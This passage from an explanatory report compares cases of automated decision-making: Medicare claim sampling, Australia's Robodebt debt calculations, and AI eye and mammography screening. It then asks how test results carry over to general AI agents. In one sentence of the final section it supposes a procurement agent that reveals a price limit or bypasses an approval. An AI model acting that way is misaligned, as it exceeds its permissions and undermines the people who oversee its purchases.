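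Medicare estimates its improper payments each year. Separate reviewers take a random sample of claims, ask for the medical records and decide whether each payment met the rules. For the 2024 fiscal year, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, estimated that 7.66% of spending, or $31.7 billion, was improper. CMS pays these reviewers, so the estimate isn't fully independent, but they don't work for the contractors that paid the claims. Much of the total comes from claims with missing or inadequate paperwork, and some of the patients in those cases may well have needed the treatment.

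Those figures imply an average payment of about $400 or less per claim and improper payments of about $30 per claim. A review that cost more than $30 would lose money on the average claim, even if the reviewer caught every improper payment. On a $15,000 hospital bill, the same review could easily save more than it cost. Medicare therefore keeps human checks for selected cases and requires advance approval for some items, such as certain power wheelchairs.

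Doctors and hospitals have to return overpayments, and those who knowingly submit false claims face penalties. Medicare loses whatever it doesn't recover. The annual sample has measured the problem for years without solving it, and a company should consider that before offering a sampling audit as a substitute for review.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Government computers compared the income people had reported with tax records and found hundreds of thousands of discrepancies a year. Previously, staff had investigated only about 20,000 of these a year, and could ask employers for payslips before deciding that someone owed money.

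From 2016, an online system took over most of this work. It prompted the person to explain the difference, sometimes years after the event. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove what they had earned, the system calculated a debt from the tax records.

The calculation was wrong for many people because benefits depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax office often had only a yearly total, which the system spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a waiter earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lost his job and truthfully reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. The system would average his earnings to A$500 a fortnight, so he would appear to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight he claimed.

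According to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

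#### Which harm came from removing people

The Royal Commission's evidence points to two separate failures. First, the department stopped having staff investigate cases. A member of staff who phoned the waiter's employer would have learned when the job ended and closed the case. Without that work, the burden of proof fell on the person with the least access to the records. Second, automation allowed the department to pursue far more people than its investigators had ever handled, so staff numbers no longer limited the damage.

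The second failure was the calculation. The law required evidence of what a person had earned in the relevant fortnights, so a yearly average alone couldn't prove a debt. Human review wouldn't have made the calculation lawful. A reviewer who only had to confirm that the software had divided A$13,000 by 26 would have approved the waiter's debt. In the scheme's first year, staff still processed cases by hand, and they also used averages when they had nothing else.

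Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method might not comply with the law, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts based on it. The department followed these decisions in individual cases but kept using the method until November 2019. Adding more case reviewers would not have solved the problem, because the scheme needed someone with the power to stop it entirely.

There is no breakdown of the A$1.76 billion between these failures. Reviewers with the authority and time to obtain payslips would probably have prevented many of the false debts, but quick approvals on a screen would have prevented few. The department also hadn't tested the method properly. When asked, it told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it hadn't modelled how many debts would be too high. The cost fell first on the people who received the demands, and later on taxpayers, who funded refunds and compensation.

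### Conditions that went with success

Five features might explain why some of these cases went better than others: a narrow task, an outcome someone can check, a measured human baseline, a way to reach a person, and continued auditing.

| Case | Narrow task | Checkable outcome | Human baseline | Route to a person | Continued audit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye screening | Yes, one disease | Yes, by expert grading | Yes, from earlier studies | Specialist after a positive result | New trials for new versions | Met its targets |
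| MASAI | Yes, one kind of scan | Yes, with follow-up | Yes, in the same trial | A radiologist reads every scan | Follow-up between screenings | More cancers found with less reading |
| Utah | Partly, about 190 drugs | Partly, since harm may be slow | No | Doctor on request or by rule | Monthly samples planned | Unproven |
| Medicare claims | No, nearly all kinds of care | Yes, if records exist | No | Appeals and some advance approvals | Yearly random sample | 7.66% of spending improper |
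| Robodebt | Yes, one calculation | Yes, with payslips | No | Appeals, but little help early on | None that stopped it | Unlawful debts |

Robodebt performed a single calculation, so a narrow task isn't enough to make removing human review safe. Its results could also be checked, but the department sent demands without checking them. A right of appeal didn't protect people who were ill, had moved house or believed the government's figure.

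In the two clear successes, unlike in the other cases, researchers compared the system with a human baseline and with correct answers from outside the system before it was used more widely. In Utah, the AI is judged by whether doctors agree with it, which is a weaker test because a doctor who sees only what the AI collected may make the same mistakes. Medicare measures errors after it pays, and Robodebt's operators assumed the calculation was correct.

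Incentives may matter as much as any of the five features. The maker of the eye system is liable when the system fails. But under Robodebt, false debts brought in money, so the organisation best placed to find the errors benefited from them in the short term.

These five cases are evidence against the idea that a company can make it safe to remove human review by adding an appeal form or an audit after launch. Five cases can't prove any of this, especially since they differ in many ways and two kept a good deal of human review.

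### How far this carries over to general agents

The eye system stayed the same throughout its trial, so the results apply to the product that the FDA authorised. A later version used a cheaper handheld camera that took one picture of each eye instead of two. The system's maker paid for a new study, which enrolled patients at eight clinics over about nine months, and the FDA advised on the design (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). In that time, a company's general agent may get several new models and new instructions and tools.

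A trial's results don't automatically apply after the software is updated, even if the new version is better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the mammography software, including the one MASAI used. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. MASAI used that score to decide which scans got a second reader, so installing the update would change which scans got one.

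General agents' mistakes are also harder to list. The eye software can wrongly flag a patient, wrongly clear one or fail to give a result. A procurement agent can misread a clause, choose the wrong supplier, reveal a price limit or bypass an approval, and good results on one of these are weak evidence about the others. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher whom TechTarget quotes on the Utah pilot, also warns of scope creep, in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it faced before.

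The accuracy figures from these medical systems therefore don't apply to a contract agent, but a company can use the same testing method. It can restrict the agent to one task, fix its version, compare its work with correct answers and with its staff's work, and repeat the test when anything changes. Old contracts make the test easy to repeat, but they can't show how the agent will negotiate with a supplier who responds to it, so people still need to check the first live cases after an update.
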